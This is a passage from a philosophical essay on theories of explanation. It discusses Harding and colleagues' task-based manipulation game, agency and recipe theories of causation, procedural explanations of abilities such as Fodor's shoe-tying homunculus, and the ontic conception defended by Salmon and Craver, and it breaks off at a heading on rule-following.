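Often Alice can't list Bob's possible tasks. For these cases Harding and colleagues propose a stand-in called the *manipulation game*. Bob picks one variable to intervene on. His reward is the total probability of the possible sets of background facts under which some change to that variable would have reversed the explanandum.

In the example of Alice's tan, suppose that Rome, sun and salon are each present half the time, independently of one another, which gives eight equally likely combinations. Changing whether she was in Rome alters the tan only in the two combinations where it was sunny there and she didn't go to the salon, so Rome scores 1/4. Sun scores 1/4 by the same reasoning. Changing whether she went to the salon alters the tan in every combination except the two where she was in Rome and it was sunny, so the salon scores 3/4.

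If Bob already knows the rule for tans, he will pick the salon whatever Alice tells him about her week, because the game's rewards don't depend on what actually happened. "I was just in Rome!" therefore has a goodness of exactly zero in the game, even if Alice never went to a salon. This is odd, because it was the authors' opening example of a good explanation. In its basic form, the game rewards Bob for learning how tans come about, but not for learning how Alice got hers. The authors acknowledge that the game is insensitive to the actual facts, and they mention a variant that isn't.

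The game does better when Bob doesn't know the causal structure. In the fire example, suppose that one house in five has a thatched roof and droughts occur three years in five. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so it scores 0.6, while changing the drought scores only 0.2. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, so it scores 0.4, while changing the drought scores 0.8. A helpful Alice will therefore mention the rarer factor when both are needed and the more common one when either is enough.

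Psychologists had already found that people choose causes in this way, and listeners also seem to reason backwards from the choice. *Inference from explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) found that people can make the same two inferences as the pragmatic listener. Those who knew the causal structure could infer from an explanation whether the cited cause was normal, and those who knew how normal the cause was could infer the structure.

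This is good evidence that people treat explanations as choices made by a speaker who could have said something else, but much weaker evidence that the speaker chooses what is useful. When all the variables are yes-or-no, a variable's score in the game equals a causal version of ΔP, a measure of causal strength that psychologists have used for decades. A speaker who named the strongest cause without considering what the listener will do would therefore make the same choices. Kirfel and colleagues found the pattern both when "normal" meant common and when it meant permitted. The game's scores depend only on how often things happen, so they don't predict the result for "permitted" without a further assumption.

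### Explanatory virtues and the assumptions behind them

Philosophers often list qualities that make one explanation better than another. Harding and colleagues try to derive five of these qualities from their measure instead of adding them as rules. A good explanation suits the listener's interests and background knowledge, cites relationships that hold across different conditions, is short and simple, and has the right level of detail.

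The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had made it part of their definition that an explanation must tell the listener something he didn't know and contain nothing superfluous. Harding and colleagues think both are good practice but shouldn't be required, and they give a counterexample to each requirement.

In one example, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is part of the reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether to apologise for that too. Alice has time to name only one cause before Charlie comes back, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that, but he can infer that the birthday didn't matter, because Alice would have mentioned it if it had. He therefore avoids an awkward apology.

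In the counterexample about length, both of Bob's flatmates stole some milk, and he wants to confront whoever did it. "Charlie took it" is true and short, but "Charlie and Dana each took some" is better because Bob then knows to confront both. With the paper's rewards, Alice does best to give the short answer only if the longer one requires more than half a point of extra effort.

The example for choosing the right level of detail is a pigeon that pecks at anything red and has just pecked at a scarlet target. Most people would rather hear that it pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, although both are true. Franklin-Hall (2016) argued in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that early versions of Woodward's theory could not show why a less fine-grained explanation is ever better. Harding and colleagues imagine that Bob is about to buy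 targets for a demonstration. If Alice tells him that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, he will infer that only scarlet works and won't buy crimson ones.

In each case the authors choose a task in which the virtue helps the listener. If the shop sold only scarlet targets, "red" would be no more useful to Bob than "scarlet". The authors accept that the best explanation for listeners with unusual beliefs or interests may lack some of the standard virtues. This makes the account testable. If people still preferred "red" when nothing Bob could do depended on it, the preference would need another source. A defender could reply that people had some broader task in mind, but if that task were very abstract, a critic could object that the account no longer rules anything out.

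The derivations also assume that Alice knows the true causal situation and speaks only to help Bob. Harding and colleagues say that future work could drop both assumptions. Without them, the pragmatic listener's inferences become risky. Because Alice didn't mention the birthday, Bob concludes that it didn't matter, but she may not have known about it or may have wanted to spare his feelings.

A speaker can be perfectly helpful without being truthful, because the formula for choosing messages contains no penalty for falsehood. Suppose Maya's friend knows about tomorrow's heating but not about tonight's tea. If he tells her the kettle is faulty and she believes him, she will use the old heater and score 1, the same as if he had told her the truth. We can refuse to call his answer an explanation because the kettle had no fault, but then truth is a separate requirement from usefulness. A falsehood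 is more likely to hurt the listener when she has a wider range of tasks. This one would already keep Maya from making tea tonight, since she would think the kettle was faulty.

Some why-questions have no obvious task. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard concede in a shorter paper, *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, that scientists ask questions that will never bear on a concrete decision they face, and that extending the framework to these questions needs more philosophical work. The model also assumes that the listener has all the relevant variables in mind and is unsure only about their values and how they are connected, which isn't true of a baker who has never heard of microbes. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce something the listener had never considered.

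## Explanation as instructions for producing the thing explained

"Replace your roof" tells Bob what to do about fires. An instruction can also tell someone how to produce the thing he asked about, for example "Hold a flame to dry thatch and the house will burn." Several philosophers have thought that a claim about causes amounts to a recipe of this kind. If they are right, and if explaining an event means citing its cause, then explaining an event means saying how someone could produce it. Others have held a similar view about abilities, that we explain how a person ties her shoes or multiplies two numbers by writing out steps that would accomplish the task.

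Both views go further than the instruction claim, which was only that useful information can take the form of instructions. On both views, the explanation is a set of instructions for producing the thing explained.

### Recipes for events

The philosopher Douglas Gasking proposed in "Causation and Recipes" (1955) that people say A causes B when producing something like A is a way of getting something like B. His main example was iron that glows when hot. The heat and the glow arrive together. On his account, we say that the heat makes the iron glow, and not the other way round, because we can make iron glow by heating it but can't heat it by making it glow.

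In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) sets out Gasking's answer. We have a general technique for making things hot, which is to put them on a fire. It works on water as well as iron, and it also makes iron glow. We have no general technique for making things glow. We can make iron glow only by heating it, so we call the heat the cause of the glow. Gasking imagined a world in which people could make anything glow, and in which doing so also heated iron but not most other things. He thought they would call the glow the cause of the heat.

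Strandin finds a serious fault in Gasking's theory, which implies that nothing can be both a cause and an effect. Gasking distinguishes cause from effect by requiring a general technique for producing the cause and none for producing the effect. In a sourdough starter, bacteria make acid, and the acid lets the yeasts take over. There must be no general technique for producing the acidity, because it is an effect of the bacteria, yet there must be one, because the acidity causes the yeasts' success. Nearly every cause we know of has causes of its own, so the theory rules out most of the causes it was meant to cover.

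Later versions drop that requirement. The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright wrote in 1971 that "p causes q" means that I could bring about q if I could do p. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. By this they mean that B must be more likely supposing someone freely chooses to bring about A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Its reading falls before a storm because low pressure produces both the fall and the storm. If someone turns the dial by hand, the reading no longer correlates with storms, so it does not cause them.

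### Earthquakes, volcanoes and galaxies

The Sun's heat melts snow and moving continents cause earthquakes, but nobody can make the Sun cooler or move a continent. If a causal claim is a recipe for producing the effect, it is hard to see what these claims could mean.

Gasking's own example was the melting of the polar ice cap, which raised the sea in a past geological epoch. No one melted it, he said, but people can produce events of the same *sort*. Alexander Rosenberg objected in 1973 that a bucket of melting ice and a melting ice cap are the same sort of event because they are causally alike, so the theory relies on the notion of causation it is meant to explain. Strandin thinks Gasking can answer this objection here, since both events are water turning from solid to liquid, but doubts that every case will be so easy.

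Von Wright tried dividing the event into smaller events of a kind people can cause. No one can make Vesuvius erupt, but the destruction of Pompeii consisted of many smaller events, such as roofs collapsing under a load and stones falling on people's heads. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory*, James Woodward replies that this won't help with the gravitational attraction between galaxies. If we say that galaxies attract each other in the way that the Earth attracts a dropped stone, the natural way to explain the likeness is that both obey the same law of gravitation, which has nothing to do with what anyone can do.

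Menzies and Price discussed the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Seismologists can build and manipulate simulations of moving plates, and if a simulation resembles the real plates in the right respects, we can infer that friction between the plates caused the earthquake. Woodward objects that small models often mislead, because a process that hardly matters in a laboratory can matter a great deal over hundreds of miles. To know that a model resembles the real thing in the right respects, we must already know that the same causes are at work in both.

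The remaining option is to give up on resemblance and rely on a conditional claim. Popa argues in *Causality, Human Action, and Experimentation* that this was von Wright's real position. Von Wright held that if we could produce the cause, we would thereby bring about the effect, and that this is true or false whether or not anyone ever acquires the ability to produce the cause. Woodward doubts that such a claim is always clear enough to assess. For example, the very early universe was too hot for atoms, let alone for anything we would recognise as an agent, so it is hard to say what imagining someone acting in it would involve.

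This last reply seems the most promising of the four, but it loses much of what made causal claims look like recipes. "If someone had held the plates still, there would have been no earthquake" may be true and may well explain the earthquake, but nobody can follow it as an instruction.

### Whether "producing" is already causal

Rosenberg also complained that "making iron glow" just means "causing iron to glow". A theory that explains causing in terms of making would then be circular.

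Menzies and Price answered that we learn what it is to bring something about from experience, not from a definition. From an early age, everyone has the experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. We can get the idea from these cases without first having a general notion of causation, much as a child learns what red is from samples.

Von Wright answered by distinguishing the *result* of an action from its *consequences*. If I open a window, the result is that the window opens, and a consequence is that there is fresh air in the room. The result causes the consequence. But the action doesn't cause its result, he said, because the result is part of the action. If the window stays shut, I haven't opened it. Causation therefore comes in only after the action, so the theory can explain causation in terms of action without circularity.

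Strandin notes that Donald Davidson, who held a rival theory of action, would have disputed this. The connection is logical only when we describe the action as "opening the window". If we describe the same action as "turning the handle and pushing", it doesn't follow that the window opened, and the push looks like an ordinary cause. Von Wright himself accepted that the arm's movement, as a physical event, causes the window to open. His distinction shows something about how we describe actions, but it does not obviously remove causation from them.

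Another difficulty arises whatever "making" means. Someone might look at the air pressure and freely choose to set the barometer to match. The reading would then correlate with storms again, though it still wouldn't cause them. Or a doctor might freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because they expected to. To exclude these cases, we have to add that the act may be connected with the outcome only through the thing it changes. Hitchcock and Woodward put this condition on interventions, and it is itself causal.

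Some philosophers accept that the account is circular but deny that this is harmful. Yehudah Freundlich's *The Causation Recipe* (1977) defended Gasking against Rosenberg. According to Strandin, Freundlich took the theory to describe how we test for causal relations and why they run in one direction. Woodward argues that we can find out whether barometers cause storms without already knowing the answer, though we do need to know some causal facts about the hand that turns the dial. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price argues that his and Menzies's view is closer to Woodward's than Woodward thinks, but grants that it left out some things Woodward was right to stress.

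Freundlich's defence works well as an account of how people discover causes, but Strandin points out that it doesn't show that being a cause consists in being something people could manipulate. For example, someone can discover that a wire is live by touching it, but it was live before they touched it.

A recipe that works may not explain a particular event. Strandin observes that people can also make iron glow by running a strong enough current through it, but a horseshoe in a forge glows because of the fire. We could require the recipe to match what happened to this horseshoe. It would then explain the glow because it describes the horseshoe's history, and whether anyone could use it to make another glowing horseshoe would be irrelevant. The same problem arises with explanations of abilities, where it is harder to notice because we usually can't see the process.

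### Steps that make up an ability

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, contrasted two ways of describing a circle. The first, which he called a *state description*, defines a circle as all the points at the same distance from a given point. This helps someone recognise a circle. The second, which he called a *process description*, helps her make one. It is an instruction to hold one arm of a compass still and rotate the other until it comes back to where it started. Simon counted blueprints as state descriptions and recipes as process descriptions.

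Simon thought that much problem-solving consists in getting from a description of what we want to a description of actions that will produce it. For a circle drawn with a compass, neither description includes the reason they agree, which is that the compass stays open at the same width throughout, and a child can draw excellent circles for years without noticing this.

Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, gave a process description of tying one's shoes in which a little man in your head keeps a library. When you decide to tie your shoes, he fetches the volume on shoe-tying and reads the instruction to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button labeled with those words, and wheels, levers and hydraulics move your hand to the lace. He continues this way until he reaches the word "end", then puts the book back.

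An obvious objection is that the little man needs explaining at least as much as the shoe-tying does. Fodor replied that the instructions provided the explanation, and that the little man only stood in for mechanisms psychologists couldn't yet describe. He also suggested how to start replacing the little man. The order to grasp the lace could go to a foreman in charge of grasping, who supervises workers with much simpler jobs, such as looking for traces of shoelace or bending the fingers of the left hand.

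Hardly anyone can recite the book on shoe-tying, so if people have it, they know its contents only *tacitly*. That is, stored rules or principles guide their actions without being consciously accessible. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, suggest that Fodor's paper may be the first philosophical account of this way of explaining abilities. By the time they wrote, this approach was the main strategy in cognitive science, and researchers had applied it to speech, vision and mathematical problem-solving.

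Robert Cummins turned the strategy into a general theory in *Functional Analysis* (1975) and *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983). To analyse an ability, we break it into simpler abilities and say how a system organises them, so that exercising them in that order amounts to exercising the original one. His model was an assembly line, which can build a complicated product because each station does one small job and the jobs are in the right order. He thought an analysis explains more when the small jobs are much simpler than the whole and different in kind from it, and when their organisation accounts for much of the ability. For example, "tie the left shoe, then tie the right" correctly analyses the ability to tie a pair of shoes but explains almost nothing.

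The five steps for a sourdough starter do better by this standard, because stirring and waiting are much simpler than keeping a colony of microbes alive. But the steps analyse the baker's ability to make a starter rather than the starter's ability to raise bread.

### Who reads the instructions?

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that intelligent action can't always depend on consulting instructions. Tanney (2009) restates the argument in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*. People can consult a rule well or badly, because they can pick the wrong rule or misapply the right one. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, consulting that rule intelligently would require consulting another, and so on forever, so nobody would ever start the action itself.

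Lewis Carroll had told a similar story about logic in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he doesn't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the premises are true, then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise adds this as a third premise and asks why he should accept the conclusion now. Achilles needs a fourth premise, then a fifth, and so on. He wants the Tortoise to *draw* the conclusion, and adding another premise can't make him do that.

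The shoe-tying book has the same limitation. If the little man doesn't know how to act on "take the left free end", it won't help him to read "when you see the word 'take', take it".

Fodor used a version of Ryle's regress himself. He wrote that the little man has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but no separate one on speaking it fluently. If speaking Latin well needed its own instructions, following those well would need still more. People who speak Latin well do the same thing as people who speak it badly, only better. That seems a sensible answer, though it means the instructions may explain how someone can speak Latin at all but not why she speaks it better than her classmates.

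His reply to the regress as a whole, which Tanney takes from his later book *The Language of Thought*, relies on a comparison with computers. Programmers write in one language, and the computer translates it into machine language, which corresponds directly to the machine's physical states. Nothing has to read the machine language, because engineers have built the hardware so that its states follow one another in the way the instructions require. Daniel Dennett wrote that in a computer, a command to dig goes "straight to the shovel".

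For example, a circuit that adds two binary digits has two input wires, each carrying a high voltage for 1 or a low voltage for 0. One output wire goes high when exactly one input is high. A second output wire, for the carry, goes high when both inputs are high. We could write this behavior down as rules, but the circuit works without containing a list of them. The input voltages switch transistors on and off, which changes the output voltages. With enough of these circuits, a machine can add long numbers, and it can multiply by adding repeatedly.

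Tanney takes from the cognitive scientist Michael Dawson three conditions that such an analysis must meet. Each job must break down into simpler ones, there must be a principled reason for stopping, and it must be clear how a physical thing could do the jobs at the bottom. The multiplying machine meets all three, so the regress doesn't rule out explaining an ability by procedures, though the explanation has to end in something that happens without anyone following an instruction. Fodor admitted in 1968 that he knew of no correct theory of the mechanisms involved in tying shoes.

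Tanney thinks the reply achieves much less than its supporters suppose. If the explanation can stop at "it's just built that way", why can't it stop a level earlier? Perhaps people learn a language through training and practice, and end up able to speak it without any inner rulebook. Fodor answered that we learn English and so need to explain how, whereas the inner language is innate. Tanney objects that this assumes learning English requires an inner language.

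She is right that the computer example shows a system *could* work using a stored procedure that nobody reads. We need further evidence to know whether a particular person or machine does work that way.

Her other objection is that a rule is normally a standard people can fail to meet. As a child she put a cup of milk into oatmeal cookies when the recipe called for a tablespoon, and the recipe showed what had gone wrong. A circuit can't disobey the laws of physics, even when it is broken. For a computer, one can answer that the designers set the standard, since they built the circuit to add. It is less clear who sets it for a brain. Wittgenstein raised a related puzzle about what makes one way of following a rule the correct one, and John Searle asked whether a machine that carries out a procedure thereby understands anything.

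### Two ways to multiply

Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but they don't follow them the way a cook follows a recipe. According to Tanney, Fodor explained the difference by saying that when an organism follows a rule, a representation of the rule is one of the causes of its behaviour. A planet contains no representation of Kepler's laws that makes it move as it does. On this account, someone whose behaviour fits a set of instructions is following them only if a representation of them helps cause that behaviour.

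Suppose two clerks sit behind a screen. Customers pass them pairs of whole numbers and get the products back. Ruth starts from zero and adds the first number once for each unit in the second. Omar uses the column method taught at school and a memorised times table. When they are careful, they give the same answers.

| | Ruth: repeated addition | Omar: column method |
|---|---|---|
| 38 × 12 | 12 additions | 4 products from the table, then add two rows |
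| 12 × 38 | 38 additions | 4 products from the table, then add two rows |
| 38 × 91 | 91 additions | 4 products from the table, then add two rows |
| A likely wrong answer to 38 × 12 (correct: 456) | 418 or 494, from losing count by one | 446, from forgetting to carry the 1 |

If each addition takes Ruth two seconds, she needs 24 seconds for 38 × 12 and just over three minutes for 38 × 91. Omar needs about the same time for both.

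Suppose a customer writes out the column method as an explanation of how Ruth multiplies. His instructions produce every answer she gives when she is careful, and anyone who learned them could take over her job. They are complete as instructions for producing the thing he wanted to explain. But Ruth doesn't follow them, and he can't learn from them why 38 × 91 takes her so long or why she sometimes says 494. The same problem can arise when a language model describes how it did a sum.

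If the waiting times and the mistakes also need explaining, fewer procedures fit, but there is still more than one. A third clerk, Inés, might work by doubling. For 38 × 12 she doubles 38 to get 76, 152 and 304, and then adds 152 to 304, since 12 is 4 plus 8. That takes four additions, and 38 × 91 takes ten. Like Omar, she is far quicker than Ruth on the second problem, so a customer who had ruled out repeated addition might think she was using the column method too. He would need more careful timing, or a record of her mistakes, to tell doubling from the column method.

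A more direct test is to change something inside the process. If someone convinces Omar that 8 × 2 is 18, his answer to 38 × 12 becomes 458, while Ruth's stays at 456 because she never uses the table. The stored table is therefore among the causes of his answers but not hers, which is the difference Fodor's criterion requires.

Two systems can also give the same answers when only one of them has relevant rules to follow. Stich and Nichols give the example of an engineer who wants to predict how a new plane will behave. She can calculate it from aerodynamic theory or test a model in a wind tunnel. They use this example to introduce a dispute over how people predict one another's behaviour. On the standard view, we tacitly apply a theory of how people behave. Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed instead that we feed pretend beliefs and desires into our own decision-making and see what we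 would decide. Stich and Nichols argue against this proposal, but if it were true of someone, she could predict other people well without any stored rules about behaviour, even though a psychologist could write a rulebook that matched all her predictions.

Cummins guarded against this mistake by requiring that we be able to trace the simple abilities at the bottom of an analysis to the make-up of the system. Otherwise, we have no reason to think we have described how *this* system does the job rather than how some system could.

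Someone who thinks of explanations as instructions can agree, and say that explaining an ability means giving the procedure the system actually follows. This view correctly implies that the column method explains how Omar multiplies but not how Ruth does. But a beginner could learn to multiply from either clerk's procedure, so being good instructions can't be what makes the column method explain Omar's answers. It explains them because it describes how he reaches them, and it would do so even if nobody else ever used it.

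## The view that explanation does not depend on use

Omar's column method explains whether or not anyone uses it, and several philosophers would say the same of scientific explanations in general. In their view, the facts about an event determine what explains it, regardless of what anyone wants the explanation for.

### A proof without an audience

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, Hempel wanted a notion of explanation that does not depend on the audience. He accepted that an account can make something plain to one person and leave another baffled, but pointed out that the same is true of proofs. An argument that satisfies a beginner may not count as a proof for a mathematician, and the mathematician's proof may be unintelligible to the beginner. Yet mathematicians also have a notion of proof on which an argument either proves a theorem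 or doesn't, regardless of who reads it.

Michael Scriven objected that people can explain things without language, for example by showing a Yugoslav mechanic what has gone wrong with the car. Hempel replied that this was like objecting to a definition of mathematical proof because it doesn't fit the word "proof" in "86 proof Scotch".

He also described a man in a newspaper story whose house went cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television was directly under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. This answer might satisfy the man even if he did not know how a thermostat works. For Hempel, the answer explains the cold because laws connect a warm thermostat to a cold house, and those laws hold whatever the man knows or wants.

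The comparison with proof shows that the idea of explanation without an audience makes sense, but it doesn't provide a definition. Mathematicians can check a formal proof line by line against fixed rules. Hempel proposed rules for explanation too, but they wrongly allowed a flagpole's height to be explained by the length of its shadow.

### Jon and the ions

Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, noticed that Hempel had described explanation in two ways in the same essay. Near the beginning, Hempel says an explanation shows that the event was to be expected, and at the end he says it shows how the event fits into a pattern of laws. An explanation usually does both. But if a radioactive atom decays in a particular minute when the odds were heavily against it, the decay was not to be expected, even though it falls under a law that gives the odds exactly. Peter Railton argued that in such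 cases we should keep the law and drop the expectation. Since expecting is something people do, dropping it also means that the account of explanation no longer refers to people.

Salmon agreed, and called this view the *ontic* conception, meaning that explanations consist in how events fit into causal and other patterns in the world. Alberto Coffa held a strong form of it, on which explanations exist whether or not anyone discovers them. In 1976, many people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia fell ill at nearly the same time. Nobody could explain the outbreak until investigators identified the *Legionella* bacterium and found where it had come from, but on Coffa's view the outbreak had an explanation all along.

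Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, defends the ontic conception by looking at how people use the word "explain". Suppose a lecturer named Jon teaches a class about the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. We can say that Jon explains the action potential, or that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains it. But it would be very odd to say that Jon and the flow of ions explain it, because Jon teaches people about action potentials while the ions produce them. Craver thinks that "explain" has a further sense when applied to a scientific model, and another when applied to a representation in Jon's mind.

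Craver argues that all these other senses depend on the one that applies to the ions. Suppose Jon tells his class that action potentials come from black holes inside the cell, and the students follow him perfectly and repeat this in the exam. The lecture succeeded as communication, but the students don't understand action potentials. We have to mention the ions to say what went wrong, but we can describe the ions without mentioning Jon. Craver concludes that questions about lectures, diagrams and usable models are "downstream" of the question of what explains what. Michael Strevens took a similar view in a 2008 passage that Harding and colleagues quote. He thought philosophers should study how scientists communicate in order to see past it, as astronomers might study atmospheric distortion.

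The black-hole lecture is a convincing argument that an explanation has to get the causes right, but it doesn't show which of many accurate lectures is best. Craver grants that the full causal structure is often too complicated to communicate directly, so Jon has to leave most of it out. Craver can still compare accurate accounts without considering the audience. A model that divides memory into encoding, storage and retrieval may be true but shallow, and it becomes deeper as neuroscientists fill in how each part works. But his reasons for wanting such detail include that it helps people predict what will happen if a part breaks and reveals "knobs and levers" they could use for control, and a defender of the task view would say that these are tasks.

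### Three roles for tasks

The task view comes in at least three versions, and arguments that damage one may leave the others alone.

On the *defining version*, information explains something if and only if it helps someone with a task involving that thing. On the *ranking version*, an explanation must cite causes, and tasks then determine which explanations are better. Harding and colleagues defend this version, since they build causation into the meaning of "because". On the *practice version*, people have a practice of asking for and giving explanations because explanations are often useful, but a particular explanation may be useless and still be an explanation.

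Philosophers who separate explanation from use can accept the practice version. Salmon remarks that explanations help people prevent epidemics and air crashes. He treats this as a benefit beyond the understanding they give, not as what makes them explanations.

### An extinction and an eclipse

One argument against the task view is that some explanations don't seem to serve any task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, a standard example of a scientific explanation is that the dinosaurs died out because a large asteroid hit the Earth about 66 million years ago. Nobody can use this explanation to prevent the extinction.

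Harding and colleagues can reply that explanations of past events often help with *forward-looking* decisions. Bob asked about a house that had already burned down because whatever burned it might also burn his. We can also learn from the extinction of the dinosaurs what large asteroids do, which would be useful if another one were approaching. Other decisions are *backward-looking*, such as whether to blame someone or what to apologise for.

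The laws that explain an event can be useful even if the event can never happen again. Hempel observed that the solar eclipse of 20 July 1963 was unrepeatable simply because it had a date. The laws that explain it still help astronomers predict other eclipses.

A harder case is a retired palaeontologist who knows what asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions do to the climate, but not which of them killed the dinosaurs. She reads that it was the asteroid. Although she has learned nothing new about how asteroids or volcanoes work, has nobody to blame, and will never dig for fossils again, she has surely received an explanation.

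This counts against the defining version unless its defender can find her a task. It is also awkward for the ranking version, because an explanation that seems perfectly good gets no credit for being useful. For example, it would score zero in the basic manipulation game, which rewards only knowledge of how things generally work. A defender of the ranking version can say that she has still received an explanation, because it correctly cites a cause, even though it is of no use to her. But many people would call it a *good* explanation, which is harder for the defender to accept. The practice version can accept this case because it allows for useless explanations.

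### Barometers and tables of planets

The opposite problem is that useful information may not explain anything. A sailor who sees her barometer fall sharply knows to head for harbour, but, as Salmon notes, the reading doesn't explain the storm. Similarly, a navigator might find Mars with a table based on the assumption that the planets go round the Earth. The table might be accurate enough for every voyage he makes, but it wouldn't explain why Mars is where it is. As Craver says, a false model may predict well and give people only the illusion of understanding.

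Information can be true without being an explanation. Researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging to infer which parts of the brain are active from changes in blood oxygen. Craver points out that these changes don't explain the activity, because the activity causes them. He adds that people can predict the start of a ballgame from the national anthem, but the anthem doesn't explain why the game starts.

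Together these cases refute the defining version as it stands. A defender could respond by counting only tasks that involve changing the thing explained. Nobody can prevent a storm by tampering with a barometer, so the reading would no longer count as an explanation. But this restriction excludes the reading only because the reading doesn't cause the storm, as with the flagpole's shadow, so the defender might as well require causation explicitly. The ranking version already requires it, so none of these cases is a counterexample to that version.

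### Explaining to nobody in particular

We often say that something is an explanation without saying whom it is for. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, which describe how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes as ions flow through it. Povich, in *Information and Explanation*, observes that when people say "The Hodgkin-Huxley model explains the action potential", they don't mean that the model explains it to a particular person or group of undergraduates. He thinks this is a problem for anyone who holds that explaining is conveying information, whether or not they also tie explanation to tasks.

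He illustrates the problem with Fred Dretske's shell game. A peanut is under one of four shells. Alice knows that it isn't under shell 1 or shell 2, but Bob doesn't. They both see someone turn over shell 3, which is empty. Alice now knows that the peanut is under shell 4, while Bob has only ruled out shell 3. An observation that reduces the number of equally likely possibilities from n to k conveys log₂(n/k) bits of information. Alice therefore gets log₂(2/1) = 1 bit, and Bob gets log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits.

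Povich concludes that three attractive claims can't all be true:

- Explaining is conveying information.
- What information something conveys depends on what a particular person already knows.
- Some models are explanations without depending on what any particular person knows.

His solution is to distinguish explaining something *to* someone from explaining it *simpliciter*, which means without qualification. Let C be a set containing some, but not all, of the possible causal histories of a phenomenon. A model M explains the phenomenon to Alice if

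P(C | M and K) = 1, but P(C | K) < 1,

where K is what Alice knows apart from M. In other words, the model lets her rule out some possible causes that she couldn't rule out before. The model explains the phenomenon simpliciter if the same is true when we replace K with everything the scientific community currently knows, again apart from M. Without that exception, a model would stop being an explanation as soon as scientists learned it.

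Povich accepts that, on this account, the Hodgkin-Huxley model would not have been explanatory in the Middle Ages, because nobody then could have learned anything from it. He could have avoided this by replacing K with all truths, known or unknown. But then some models might count as explanations even if nobody could ever learn from them, and he thinks of models as things people use for their own purposes. Someone who holds the ontic conception can add that ions were already producing action potentials in medieval nerves, so the action potential had an explanation even though nobody could have given it.

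A defender of the task view can borrow this solution by considering the tasks that people in a field commonly face instead of one person's tasks. We similarly call a knife good without saying who will use it or what for. On the ranking version, these common tasks determine only how good an explanation is, because whether something is an explanation at all depends on the causes it cites. On the defining version, they also determine whether something is an explanation, so a model could become one, or stop being one, because researchers had moved on to different tasks.

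The Hodgkin-Huxley model itself suggests that this is wrong. Craver argues that some of its equations accurately describe how the membrane's conductance (how easily ions pass through it) changes but don't explain why. Hodgkin and Huxley said so themselves. Scientists could explain the change only once they had discovered channels in the membrane that open and close with the voltage. The equations lacked a description of those channels, and using the equations for a different purpose would not have supplied it.

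### Is curiosity a task?

The task view can cover the retired palaeontologist if finding out why the dinosaurs died counts as a task. But then any explanation would be useful to someone who wanted it, and the view might not exclude any explanation.

Whether it helps to call understanding an extinction a task depends on what counts as success. If success means no longer feeling puzzled, far too many things would count as explanations. In a 1966 passage that Craver quotes, Hempel warned that people may feel they understand an event after hearing that it was due to fate or to God's inscrutable plans. If success means knowing what really caused the extinction, Salmon and Craver have already said what an explanation must provide, and calling this a task adds nothing.

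This objection is most serious for the defining version, but it also threatens a ranking version that assigns people whatever task would produce the right rankings. The practice version can treat curiosity as something to explain. Perhaps people who enjoy finding out why things happen tend to pick up causal knowledge before they need it. That is a claim about people, and its truth doesn't depend on which information counts as an explanation.

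The best way to defend the ranking version is to choose an abstract task and a standard for success that doesn't mention explanation. Harding and colleagues stress that their decision problems can be very abstract, and suggest extending the manipulation game to test whether someone can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The palaeontologist can now answer better than before whether the dinosaurs would have survived if the asteroid had missed, so her explanation gets some credit even though she has no practical use for it. She could also fail the test while feeling that she understood everything, so the task isn't trivial.

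A critic could reply that anyone who can answer all such questions about an event knows its causal structure, which is what Craver said an explanation should describe. The remaining disagreement is about which questions matter most. Harding and colleagues hold that an explanation is better if it answers the questions that matter to the listener. Craver can agree that Jon should consider his students' needs when he plans his lecture, but would say that this makes him a better teacher and does not affect what explains the action potential.

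## Whether following instructions can amount to understanding

Jon's students didn't understand action potentials because what he taught them was false. Suppose he corrects the lecture and they memorize it. They can now repeat a true explanation in the exam, but that alone doesn't show that they understand it. Someone who has learned a set of instructions and carries them out perfectly may also lack understanding.

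Take a security guard, Nadia, who has to find out when someone stole a bicycle from a yard. A camera filmed the yard from ten at night until six in the morning. The bicycle is there at the start of the recording and missing at the end. Her supervisor gives her a card:

1. Go to the middle of the recording.
2. If the bicycle is there, discard everything before that point. If it is gone, discard everything after it.
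3. Go to the middle of what is left and repeat step 2, until less than a second remains.

Fifteen looks are enough, because halving 28,800 seconds fifteen times leaves about 0.9 seconds. Nadia can find the theft in a few minutes without knowing why the method works. It works because the bicycle leaves once and doesn't come back, so any frame shows whether the theft came earlier or later.

A colleague who clicks at random might stop at the same fifteen points. He would be acting *in accordance with* the card, but only Nadia is *following* it, because she uses its instructions to choose each point. Her supervisor *understands why the instructions work*. Philosophers have found it hard to say how Nadia differs from her colleague, and harder to say how she differs from her supervisor.

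### The pupil who adds two

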